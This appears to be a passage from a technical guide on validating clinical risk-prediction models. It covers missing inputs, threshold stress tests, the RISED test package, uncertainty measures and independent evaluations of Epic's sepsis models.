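The researchers tried the method on two models. The first predicts which heart surgery patients will need a ventilator for more than 24 hours, using records from 9,238 patients at a hospital in Maine. The second predicts death within ten years, using data on 13,442 people from an American health survey. For each person in the test sets, the researchers revealed the inputs one at a time, from the most important to the least, until the decision was settled.

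| Result | Prolonged ventilation | Ten-year mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in the full model | 12 | 35 |
| Patients tested | 1,848 | 2,689 |
| Decision settled with at most half the inputs | 86% | 91% |
| AUROC in those patients | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| AUROC in the rest | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Sensitivity in the rest | 60% | 62% |
| Specificity in the rest | 81% | 29% |

The figures of 86% and 91% are optimistic because they assume that the most informative inputs arrive first, while on a ward they may arrive last. Jin and colleagues also tried adding tests in order of cost, and found that for about 75% of heart surgery patients, the decision could be settled without the result of an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart). Unnecessary tests can cause long delays, and the paper cites waits of about 30 minutes for the most urgent blood counts and 40 to 224 minutes for brain MRI.

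The remaining patients mostly had scores close to the threshold. AUROC should fall somewhat in such a group, because patients with similar scores are harder to rank. But even with all 35 inputs, the model's AUROC for these patients was 0.46 (95% interval 0.38 to 0.54), which is no better than chance. Collecting the missing inputs would settle the model's decision without making it reliable, so a hospital might do better to leave the decision to a clinician.

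A settled decision can also be wrong. The method shows only that the full model would probably make the same decision, and the full model makes mistakes. Even among the 86% of heart surgery patients whose decisions were settled early, it missed 31% of those who needed prolonged ventilation.

The paper reports the full ventilation model's positive predictive value as 94% in the text but 57% in the results table. The lower figure is consistent with the other results. With a sensitivity of 67%, a specificity of 94% and an outcome in about 10% of patients, roughly 55% of flags would be correct. A hospital that relied on the higher figure would get far more false alarms than it expected.

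The method depends on realistic draws for the missing inputs. The researchers hid recorded values and found that the draws agreed well with them. But patients whose doctors ordered a test may differ from those whose doctors did not, and the researchers can't detect that difference by hiding recorded values. Two of the researchers have applied for a patent on the method, so a test by an independent group would be valuable.

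If staff can't wait, the software can use the average of the 100 scores. Jin and colleagues found that this average usually ranked patients better than a submodel trained on the same inputs. Staff can use the average to decide whether to act now and the spread of the scores to judge whether waiting could change the decision.

### Matching the method to the situation

A hospital can choose a method based on which input is missing and why. It might wait for a pending lactate result but use a submodel at a site that never measures lactate. It should then validate the combination of methods.

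| Situation | Method | Main check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can supply the input before the decision | Refuse to score and name the missing input | How many patients will have no score, and whether staff will mistake this for low risk |
| A result is pending and a short delay is safe | Calculate a provisional score, and wait if the result could change the decision | What the software does if the result never arrives |
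| Staff measure the input often and it changes slowly | Carry the last value forward | The maximum age of a value, and performance in patients whose condition is changing |
| The input adds little to the score | Insert an average, or remove the input from the model | Error rates at the threshold in patients who lack the input |
| Other data in the record predict the missing input | Regression imputation, or an average over many draws if the hospital can run it | Whether the imputation equations fit local patients |
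| A site or a large group always lacks the same inputs | Submodel | Whether enough past patients had the outcome to fit and test it |
| Many combinations of inputs are missing and the model uses decision trees | Let the model handle the gaps | Whether the pattern of gaps matches the training data |
| Missingness predicts the outcome and ordering habits are stable | Missingness indicators | Performance on later data from the same hospital |
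| The hospital requires every input, but the research data have gaps | Multiple imputation including the outcome, in development and validation only | Whether staff can really collect every input |

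## Stress-testing thresholds and missing inputs together

A stress test checks a model under changed conditions that may arise in use. It should vary the threshold and the missing inputs together, because the effect of a missing input depends on where the threshold is. If a hospital moves the threshold only on complete records and removes inputs only at the chosen threshold, both tests can give acceptable results even when the two changes together cause a failure.

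### How the threshold changes the effect of missing tests

In the laboratory-test example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. A positive test means a 40% risk and a negative test a 2.5% risk, and the model gives every patient without a test the average risk of 10%. Suppose the hospital is choosing between thresholds of 20% and 5%.

| Test results | Threshold | Flags | Ill patients found | False alarms | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Net benefit |
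|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20% | 200 | 80 | 120 | 80% | 13% | 0.050 |
| Complete | 5% | 200 | 80 | 120 | 80% | 13% | 0.074 |
| Half missing | 20% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 7% | 0.025 |
| Half missing | 5% | 600 | 90 | 510 | 90% | 57% | 0.063 |

Net benefit here uses the harm ratio that each threshold implies (1/4 at 20% and 1/19 at 5%), so it is comparable only between rows with the same threshold.

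If every patient has a test, thresholds of 5% and 20% flag the same patients, because nobody scores between them. A team that tested only complete records would conclude that the choice of threshold doesn't matter. With half the tests removed, the number of flags triples at the 5% threshold, while at the 20% threshold it halves and sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. A team that tried only the 20% threshold might expect missing tests always to reduce the number of flags.

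This happens because the 500 patients with missing tests all have the same score. Lowering the threshold from 11% to 9% would change no flags if everyone had a test, but with half the tests missing it raises the number of flags from 100 to 600. If the laboratory's analyser broke down and nobody had a result, the hospital would flag nobody at a 20% threshold and everybody at a 5% threshold.

Flagging the untested patients is reasonable at the 5% threshold, because clinicians who would act at a 5% risk should also act at 10%. The missing tests also reduce net benefit less at this threshold (0.011) than at 20% (0.025). But staff who planned for 200 flags would get 600, and only 15% of those would be correct, compared with 40% when the tests are complete. For most of the untested patients, the sensible action is probably to do the test.

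The method for filling gaps also matters more at a 5% threshold than at a 20% threshold. If the software inserts the average test value instead of using the average risk, untested patients score 4.7%. At 20%, both methods flag the same patients. At 5%, using the average risk finds 90 of the 100 ill patients, while inserting the average value finds 40 because untested patients score just below the threshold.

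Missing test results can also create a gap between groups that does not exist in complete records. Suppose the laboratory is short-staffed at night, so the test is missing for 60% of patients who arrive at night and 20% of those who arrive during the day. The two groups are otherwise alike, and 10% of patients in each are ill.

| Threshold | Arrival | Flags per 1,000 | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value | Net benefit |
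|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Night | 80 | 32% | 5% | 40% | 0.020 |
| 20% | Day | 160 | 64% | 11% | 40% | 0.040 |
| 5% | Night | 680 | 92% | 65% | 14% | 0.061 |
| 5% | Day | 360 | 84% | 31% | 23% | 0.069 |

A subgroup audit on complete records would show a sensitivity of 80% for both daytime and night-time arrivals. When the inputs that are actually missing are left out, the 20% threshold misses about two-thirds of the ill patients who arrive at night. The 5% threshold misses a smaller share of ill patients at night than during the day, but its false-positive rate is more than twice as high at night. Patients who arrive at night benefit less from the model at both thresholds, but comparing sensitivity alone would show this only at the 20% threshold.

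Something similar happened with real patients in one of the four applications in *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026). At a threshold of about 9%, models that used only vital signs and laboratory results found nearly every patient with the outcome but classified almost nobody as low risk. Models that also used demographic inputs could rule out a meaningful share of patients, the largest gain in decision quality across the four applications. According to the paper, an input can improve decisions a great deal while improving AUROC only modestly. The researchers fitted a separate model at each stage, so they measured the effect of having less information rather than the effect of an input missing from a finished model.

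Missing inputs don't always worsen a model's performance. *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* (2026) simulated loose electrodes and patient transport by randomly removing up to 30% of the vital-sign channels. AUROC stayed at about 0.826 and F1 at about 0.479 in 20 runs, probably because the remaining channels carried much of the same information. A disconnected monitor would be a harder test because it would remove all its channels at once.

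### Designing the test

The test is a grid with thresholds along one side and patterns of missing inputs along the other. To fill it in, the team needs records of past patients with known outcomes who were not in the data used to build the model. The records must show when each value became available, so that the team can hide values that arrived after the score was calculated.

The thresholds should cover the range clinicians consider reasonable for the decision and include the one the hospital plans to use. The team should also check whether the fallback method, which is whatever the software does when an input is missing, gives many patients the same score. If such a score falls inside the range, as the 10% score did in the example, the grid needs a threshold on each side of it.

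The patterns come from the inventory of inputs. For the imaginary sepsis model with age, pulse, lactate and past diagnoses, they might be as follows:

| Pattern | What the team hides | What could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gaps | Only values that arrived after the score | A normal day |
| Single input | Lactate, for everyone | A new test code that the software doesn't recognize |
| Whole panel | All laboratory results | A failed laboratory feed |
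| Early hours | Everything that takes more than 30 minutes to arrive | A score soon after arrival |
| Site without a test | Lactate, for patients at the second site | Local laboratory services |
| Gaps in one group | Past diagnoses, more often in one group than in others | Earlier care at other hospitals |

Inputs that disappear together in practice should disappear together in the test, as they did in Getzen and colleagues' experiment.

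Hiding recorded values simulates a slow laboratory or a broken data feed, but not a doctor's decision not to order a test. The team should also evaluate the model on real patients who never had the test and report those results separately.

Models that learn from which inputs are missing need a further test. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends "mask-shift stress tests", in which researchers train a model under one measurement policy and test it under another. A hospital can do this with records from two sites that order tests differently, or from before and after a change in its own ordering rules.

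In every cell, the team should handle missing inputs the way the live software does, as in validation. If the vendor won't disclose that method, the hospital can run the altered records through a test copy of the software.

For each cell, the team reports the two error rates, positive predictive value, calibration near the threshold, the number of flags per day and the number of patients with no score. It also compares the model's net benefit with that of acting on everyone and of acting on no one. It reports all of these for the whole population and for each group, because overall figures can hide the problem. In the example, the whole-hospital result would average the night and day patients.

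A grid with five thresholds, six patterns of missing inputs and four patient groups has 120 cells, and a few will look bad by chance. Before seeing any results, the team should choose the few cells it will use to decide whether the model goes ahead, and write down a limit for each. For example, it might require the model to miss no more than 40% of ill patients in any group when the laboratory feed is down, and to raise no more than 30 flags a day. The team can use the remaining cells to decide what to investigate next.

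Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, fixed eight criteria before the analysis, including an AUROC of at least 0.85 in new patients. The five models scored between 2 and 4 out of 16 points, and each received two of those points because the code was public. Adding up points this way can hide a serious failure, so a hospital would do better to treat each important limit as a separate requirement.

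**Inconclusive results.** As in the subgroup audit, the team should compare the whole confidence interval with the limit. Suppose the model misses 36% of ill patients in a group and the limit is 40%. If the group had 100 ill patients, the 95% interval would run from about 27% to 46%, which includes the limit, so the result would be inconclusive. With about 600 ill patients and the same miss rate, the upper end would fall just below 40%. For rare diseases or small groups, the hospital may have to pool several years of records or accept that it can't settle the question before launch.

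Comparisons between cells are more precise than this because the same patients appear in each one. To estimate how much sensitivity falls when an input is missing, the team should resample patients and calculate the difference each time. Comparing two separate intervals would exaggerate the uncertainty.

### The tests in RISED

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers a ready-made set of tests as an open-source software package. The name stands for reliability, inclusivity, sensitivity, equity and deployability. "Sensitivity" here means how much the flags change when the threshold moves, which is not its usual meaning.

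The main measure of it is the threshold flip rate, the share of patients whose flag changes when the threshold moves from a reference value t₀ to another value t:

flip rate = number of patients whose scores lie between t and t₀ / number of patients

The reference threshold is 50%. The package calculates the flip rate at 17 thresholds from 10% to 90%, and a model passes if the largest flip rate is no more than 10%. A second measure is the share of patients who score within five percentage points of the reference threshold, which should be no more than 15%. This share matters because Jin and colleagues found that a missing input is most likely to change the decision for patients close to the threshold.

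Reliability tests make small input changes that should not alter a patient's care, such as converting units or adding measurement noise. RISED measures the share of flags that change at a fixed threshold, averaged over all the input changes, and sets a limit of 5%. It also requires the ranking of patients to stay almost the same, with a rank correlation above 0.95. Bellibatlu and colleagues stress that the result depends on which input changes the user chooses. In their own tests, they added random noise of two sizes and multiplied patients' ages by 1.05 and 1.06, but did not remove any inputs.

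For inclusivity, the highest and lowest group AUROCs may differ by no more than 0.05, and calibration error within each group must be no more than 10 percentage points. Deployability covers the software's speed and the consistency of its explanations. The equity test compares scores with a separate measure of clinical need, but it doesn't count towards the decision because the result varies with the measure chosen.

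A test passes if the whole 95% interval is on the acceptable side of the limit, fails if the whole interval is on the other side, and is inconclusive if the interval includes the limit. The package uses the Holm–Bonferroni method to correct for running eight tests at once. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimate that a conclusive result on small differences requires about 1,500 test patients for reliability and 3,500 for the flip rate.

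They applied the tests to one artificial and six real datasets. For each dataset, they trained a new gradient-boosted tree model on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Dataset and outcome | People or visits | AUROC | Flags changed by small input changes | Largest threshold flip rate | AUROC gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial patients, adverse event | 10,000 | 0.961 | 6.4% (fail) | 19.9% (fail) | 0.059 (inconclusive) |
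| Heart clinic, 1989, heart disease | 303 | 0.867 | 7.8% (inconclusive) | 34.4% (fail) | 0.118 (inconclusive) |
| 130 US hospitals, 1999–2008, readmission | 99,492 | 0.636 | 0.04% (pass) | 49.1% (fail) | 0.262 (fail) |
| US interview survey, 2024, heart disease | 9,747 | 0.836 | 1.1% (pass) | 22.5% (fail) | 0.328 (fail) |
| US interview survey, 2023, diabetes | 27,114 | 0.839 | 1.7% (pass) | 32.5% (fail) | 0.183 (fail) |
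| US examination survey, 2021–2023, diabetes | 4,096 | 0.964 | 2.7% (pass) | 9.8% (inconclusive) | 0.075 (inconclusive) |
| US telephone survey, 2024, heart disease | 44,888 | 0.767 | 3.6% (pass) | 64.2% (fail) | 0.233 (fail) |

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that AUROC does not reveal these failures and that models with weaker inputs fail more severely. They based the limits on published conventions and advise users to adjust them, since nobody has yet checked the limits against patient outcomes after deployment.

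The verdict rules are a good template for a hospital's own tests, but some of the measures need careful interpretation. Inclusivity compares AUROC and calibration between groups, so it can fail to detect a gap in the share of ill patients the model misses at the threshold in use. The largest AUROC gap in the table, 0.328, is partly due to two racial groups with only about 14 and 26 people in the test set. Without those groups, the gap was 0.221, still well above the limit.

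The near-perfect reliability result for hospital readmission is also weaker evidence than it seems. A small change in the inputs changes whether a patient is flagged only if it moves the patient's score across the threshold. A model that scores hardly anyone near 50% will therefore pass the test at 50%, even if its flags are unstable at other thresholds. A hospital that plans to flag patients at 10% should run the reliability test at that threshold.

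### What the telephone survey result shows

The highest flip rate, 64.2%, came from a CDC telephone survey of American adults. The model used 19 facts about each person to predict whether that person reported heart disease or a past heart attack. The 2024 telephone survey had no core questions on high blood pressure or cholesterol, two of the strongest predictors. The 2024 interview survey, which included blood pressure, had a flip rate of 22.5%. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute the difference directly to the missing questions and call it a realistic case of losing inputs after deployment.

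If they are right, 64.2% is a measure of the harm from missing inputs. There are several reasons to doubt that.

Whether a change in flags is good or bad depends on who is ill, and the flip rate doesn't use that information. A model that gave every patient a score of 5% would have a flip rate of 0, because no score would lie between 10% and 90%. No patient would score near 50% either, so the model would pass both threshold tests while flagging none of the ill patients. The laboratory-test model with complete results would fail, although its scores are perfectly calibrated, because a fifth of its patients score 40% and their flags change when the threshold moves from 50% to 40%.

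The range of thresholds is also too wide. A threshold of 10% implies a harm ratio of 1/9 and one of 90% a harm ratio of 9, an 81-fold difference. Clinicians gave a range of 5% to 40% for ADNEX, over which the harm ratio varies only about 13-fold. A 90% threshold would also mean not acting on a patient with an 85% risk of disease, which few people would accept.

The share of scores between two thresholds can only grow as the thresholds move apart, so the largest flip rate must occur at one end of the range. In the telephone survey, 21.1% of respondents had the outcome. If the average score was also about 21%, at most 42% of people could have scored 50% or more, so the 64.2% flip rate must be the share who scored between 10% and 50%. Reclassifying about two-thirds of people therefore requires moving the threshold from 50% to about 10%, although the paper states that a move anywhere in the range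 would do so.

The same model passed the companion test, so no more than 15% of respondents scored between 45% and 55%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that losing the two inputs pushed scores close to the decision threshold. On the artificial data, too, the flip rate exceeded 10% only at thresholds of 25% or below and 80% or above. Moving the threshold five points from 50% changed about 2% of flags.

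The researchers trained a new model on the 2024 survey answers without the blood pressure and cholesterol questions, so it could learn the best weights for the remaining inputs. When a hospital's laboratory feed fails, its model still requires the missing inputs, and the software has to insert something in their place. The survey result describes a retrained submodel and could overstate or understate the harm in a live system.

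The prevalence of heart disease was 21.1% in the telephone survey and 7.5% in the interview survey. This difference alone could produce a large difference in flip rates. A model with little information gives everyone a score close to the prevalence. If the prevalence is 9%, all the scores are below 10% and the flip rate is 0, but if it is 11%, they are all above 10% and the flip rate is 100%. The interview survey's prevalence was below the range of thresholds that RISED examines, and the telephone survey's was inside it.

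**Excluded respondents.** The analysis kept only the 44,888 of 457,670 respondents (about 10%) who had answered every question it used. States choose which optional sets of questions to ask, so these respondents may have come mainly from certain states. They may also have been older or sicker than those excluded, which could help explain the high prevalence.

The general idea is still plausible, because removing a strong predictor does pull scores towards the average, and the two diabetes datasets fit this pattern. Their prevalences were similar, at 11.2% and 13.1%, but the flip rate was 32.5% with interview answers alone and 9.8% with laboratory results. Even this comparison favours the complete model, since one of its inputs was HbA1c, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes. The telephone survey result suggests that missing questions can matter, but it can't show how much they did.

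### A controlled test of missing inputs

The 2023 telephone survey offers a better comparison, because its core questions did cover blood pressure and cholesterol, according to the CDC. Researchers could compare results with and without these inputs in the same people:

1. They train a model on some of the 2023 respondents, using all the inputs, and make no further changes to it.
2. They score the remaining respondents with all their answers.
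3. They blank out blood pressure and cholesterol for the same people and score them again, using a realistic fallback method.
4. They train another model without the two inputs and score the same people with it.
5. They compare missed cases, false alarms, calibration and net benefit at thresholds that clinicians might use, in each group.

The difference between steps 2 and 3 is the harm from missing inputs in a live model. The difference between steps 2 and 4 is the harm from having less information, which no fallback method using the same remaining inputs can be expected to avoid. If the model does much worse in step 3 than in step 4, a submodel would be better than the fallback method.

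To study prevalence, the researchers could repeat the comparison with respondents weighted so that 7.5% have heart disease, and again with 21.1%. They should also keep people who skipped other questions, because a deployed model would have to score them.

Eniolade's study shows why the separation matters. Five models for chronic kidney disease each had an AUROC of 1.00 on test patients from the Indian hospital dataset used to build them. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, their AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, so the software inserted medians or most common values from the Indian data. But prevalence also fell, from 62.5% to 23.7%, and the definition of the disease changed. The fall in AUROC is surprising because Eniolade defined the disease in Boston using blood creatinine, which was also one of the inputs. Differences in how the two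 datasets coded their inputs might have contributed. It's unclear from the study how much of the fall came from the seven missing inputs.

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when analysts confuse a change in the population with a fault in the data. They used a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. They created two problems that look alike in the data. One was a real drop in how much subscribers used the service, and the other was a fault that set the recorded activity of a random half of subscribers to zero.

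They then estimated the model's F1 without using the new outcomes. One method reweights past subscribers to resemble current ones, which assumes that the population has changed. Another matches current records to past ones and uses the past outcomes, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1.

| What happened | Assume no change in F1 | Assume the population changed | Assume the recording changed |
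|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers were less active | Not given here | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity data were lost | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was true. When both problems occurred together, both methods were less accurate than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing each known fault, together with the change in population, on past records with known outcomes. They found that separating the fault from the population change generally improved their estimates.

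A hospital can use the same approach for a clinic that has older patients and lacks a blood test. The team would first reweight its past patients to match the clinic's ages, then remove the test instead, and then make both changes together. The results would show whether the test is worth paying for or whether the model needs recalibrating for older patients.

### Uncertainty that falls as errors rise

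Some software reports how uncertain a score is, but this may not warn hospital staff about missing inputs. Subramanian (2026), in *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation*, found that a common measure of uncertainty fell when inputs were missing.

The data recorded the forces under the feet of 165 people, with and without Parkinson's disease, as they walked. The models used 1.28 seconds of signal to predict a short stretch that began 0.16 seconds later. Subramanian then replaced part of the input with averages from the training data. The software measured uncertainty with a method called Monte Carlo dropout. It made each prediction eight times with random parts of the network switched off, then calculated how much the predictions varied.

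| Input to the transformer model | Prediction error | Variance of the eight predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.179 | 0.0295 |
| Half the time period hidden | 0.608 | 0.0136 |
| Half the sensors hidden | 0.652 | 0.0119 |

With half the time period hidden, the error more than tripled and the reported uncertainty fell by more than half, probably because a stretch of average values resembles ordinary input, so all eight versions of the network give similar answers. Even with complete input, the uncertainty was only weakly related to the error. When roughly the most uncertain half of the transformer model's predictions were withheld, the error on the rest rose slightly, from 0.179 to 0.182.

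The study differs greatly from hospital use. Its models predicted walking signals rather than a disease, and Subramanian removed the data artificially. Other measures of uncertainty might also do better. But hospitals often fill gaps with averages too, and a score based on a single average doesn't show how much the missing result could have changed it. Drawing many possible values, as Jin and colleagues did, would show this. A hospital that plans to display uncertainty should include it in the grid and check that it rises as errors increase.

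Another approach is to calibrate uncertainty separately for patients with and without a measurement. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tried this for models that predict death in hospital from data collected on the first day of intensive care. The method, conformal prediction, gives each patient a set of possible outcomes instead of a single answer. The set may contain death, survival, both or neither, and is meant to include the true outcome for 90% of patients.

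An overall figure of 90% can hide a lower figure among patients who lack a measurement. You et al. chose a measurement whose availability varied widely between hospitals, then calibrated the sets separately for patients with and without it. They tested three kinds of model on 106,488 records from 82 American hospitals and on 58,879 patients from six units of one hospital. The gap between the target and the worse group's result narrowed in all six comparisons, by a median of 1.9 percentage points.

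In the 82-hospital data, the improvement was smaller for all three models when measured one hospital at a time, and for one model it became a slight worsening. This is partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out when researchers pool hospitals. If the sets include the true outcome for 95% of patients at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the pooled figure is exactly the 90% target. Grouping patients by predicted risk also worked better across a wider range of tests than grouping them by the missing measurement. Because pooling can hide errors at individual hospitals, a hospital group should report its stress-test results for each site as well as overall.

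### Earlier work on robustness

Researchers call a model robust if it keeps working when conditions change, but they differ on which changes they mean. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 publications and identified eight meanings. One concerns missing data. The others concern altered inputs, errors in the recorded outcome, rare outcomes, the selection of inputs, choices made in building the model, new populations or settings, and deliberate attacks.

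The review counted 526 combinations of medical field, data, model and type of robustness. Altered inputs were the most common concern, at 27% of the combinations. Studies of missing data mostly used clinical records, but only about a fifth of the combinations involving those records addressed missing data. The decision threshold is not among the review's eight types of robustness. A paper that calls its model robust may have tested neither the threshold nor missing inputs, so a hospital should ask which changes the researchers tested.

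Stress tests should be realistic. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests of medical imaging models, such as making a scan brighter, don't resemble the differences between clinics and can make a model look more robust than it is. Its method instead generates realistic versions of each image that show how it might have looked from a different scanner. For models that use patient records, removing a whole laboratory panel is closer to a real difference between clinics than deleting values at random.

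The main theoretical reason for stress tests is underspecification, which Stammel and colleagues describe as models with similar validation results failing in different ways in practice. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that it should be treated as a general problem. For example, two models can be equally accurate when one relies on lactate and the other on a combination of pulse and blood pressure. Ordinary validation can't distinguish them if all the inputs are present, but only the model that relies on lactate will become less accurate when the laboratory feed fails.

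Bellibatlu and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they trained three kinds of model on the same artificial patients. The models' AUROCs were almost identical (0.955 to 0.963), but small changes to the inputs altered an average of 1.9% of flags for a random forest, 2.7% for logistic regression and 6.4% for gradient-boosted trees. Moving the threshold instead changed the most flags for the random forest (30.6%) and the fewest for logistic regression (18.6%). A developer with several equally accurate models can therefore run the grid on all of them before choosing one, with little extra work.

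## Testing at the hospital and monitoring after launch

A stress test uses past records, so it can't fully show how a model will behave on the hospital's live data. The sepsis models that Epic supplies with its record software are an example of this problem. Hundreds of American hospitals use them, and several teams have tested them independently.

### One vendor's model at several hospitals

Epic released the first version in 2018. It recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and Epic recommended alerting staff at a score of 6 or more.

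*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Ötles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 183 of the cases it found were patients who had not promptly received antibiotics from their doctors. Its AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

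Epic and the University of Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, and discarded scores calculated after a clinician had acted.

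*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same threshold to 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston and reported two very different sensitivities.

| Which sepsis cases count as found | Cases found | Cases in the calculation | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis within six hours after the alert | 550 | 3,730 | 14.7% | 7.6% |
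| Any alert during the encounter | 2,253 | 5,433 | 41.5% | 31.4% |

Neither figure is a good guide to how many patients the alert would help. The first calculation leaves out 1,703 flagged patients whose sepsis fell outside the six-hour window. With all 5,433 cases in the denominator, sensitivity would be 10%. The second calculation counts late alerts as successes, and about half of the 2,253 alerts came after sepsis had begun. Without those, sensitivity would be about 21%. The paper also reports that the other half came within six hours before onset, which conflicts with its count of 550 for that window.

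Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. For each system, the study found the threshold at which the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases.

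| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis, before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

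The new version did better than the old one at every site, but no single threshold would have suited all four. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to find 60% of its cases and would have found fewer at MetroHealth's threshold of 35.

The last row of the table concerns a missing input. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If the model detects 60% of the remaining 69.9%, it gives a usable warning for only 42% of the hospital's sepsis patients. The figure is 54% at Emory, where fewer patients lacked an early count. A hospital could raise this figure by drawing blood sooner, without changing the model or the threshold.

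*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools. The pooled AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65, and results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. For three tools, including the sepsis model, Epic's published range lay entirely above the pooled estimate. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to at least run such tools silently before using them in care.

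Epic replied in a statement to TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. It cited the four-system study as independent validation of the current sepsis model, and said it already advises customers to validate and customize models locally. Epic is right about the versions, since the pooled 0.65 comes from studies of the first sepsis model. However, more than 100 organizations were still using that model in August 2025, and the four-system study also found that performance varied widely between sites.

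### Why error rates change at a fixed threshold

Two studies of the first sepsis model at Michigan used the same threshold of 6 and found almost the same AUROC (0.63 and 0.62), but the positive predictive value was 12% in the first and 8% in the second. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays in the first study and 4.9% in the second. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, the lower prevalence would have reduced the positive predictive value from 12% to about 9%.

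Sensitivity and the false-positive rate depend on the mix of patients, as in the earlier two-group example. Patel and colleagues compare results at a threshold of 45 from two studies of Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, which predicts death within a year. Among patients with metastatic cancer, sensitivity was 63% and the false-positive rate was 30%. Among people aged 65 or over in the general population, sensitivity was 23% and the false-positive rate was 2%.

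A model's measured performance also depends on **the definition of the outcome**. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, identified 5,832 cases. The CDC's surveillance definition identified 3,881, and one based on Medicare's quality measure identified 2,366. The second version of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.85 with the CDC definition and 0.94 with the Medicare-based definition.

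Whether a flag counts as correct can depend on how sepsis is defined. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged about 42,000 encounters, and 11.4% of the flags were correct under Sepsis-3. Under the Medicare-based definition, no more than about 6% could have been correct, because there were only 2,366 cases. A hospital should therefore choose the definition that matches the patients it wants staff to treat, and use the same one when comparing results over time.

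The time window for counting an outcome can change the results as much as the outcome's definition does. In the four-system study, staff would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. Counting sepsis at any later point in the stay would have reduced that to 4 to 8 alerts. The longer window suits a decision such as adding a patient to a watch list, but it makes an urgent alert look more useful than it is.

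An alert is also less useful if doctors already suspect the disease. Dutta and colleagues recalculated AUROC using only scores from before clinicians acted. For Sepsis-3, AUROC didn't fall with scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 with scores from before the first lactate order. The paper's discussion reports no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognized sepsis, but the lactate result suggests that some of the model's accuracy depended on suspicions doctors already had.

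### Repeated scores and repeated alerts

A model that scores patients every 15 minutes has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a patient without sepsis has a 0.5% chance of a first false alarm in each eight-hour shift. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1.5% over a one-day stay and 14% over ten days. A hospital with longer stays can therefore have a higher false-positive rate per patient even if each score is equally accurate. This may partly explain the differences between the four systems, since the median patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth.

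Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured the effect of repeated scoring in 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They tested the second Epic model without local retraining, at the threshold of 25 that Epic had recommended for an initial evaluation.

The first analysis counted each stay once, using the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Sensitivity was 62%, positive predictive value was 14.5% and AUROC was 0.86. The second analysis tested, every hour, whether the highest recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was only 0.62 and the positive predictive value was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one.

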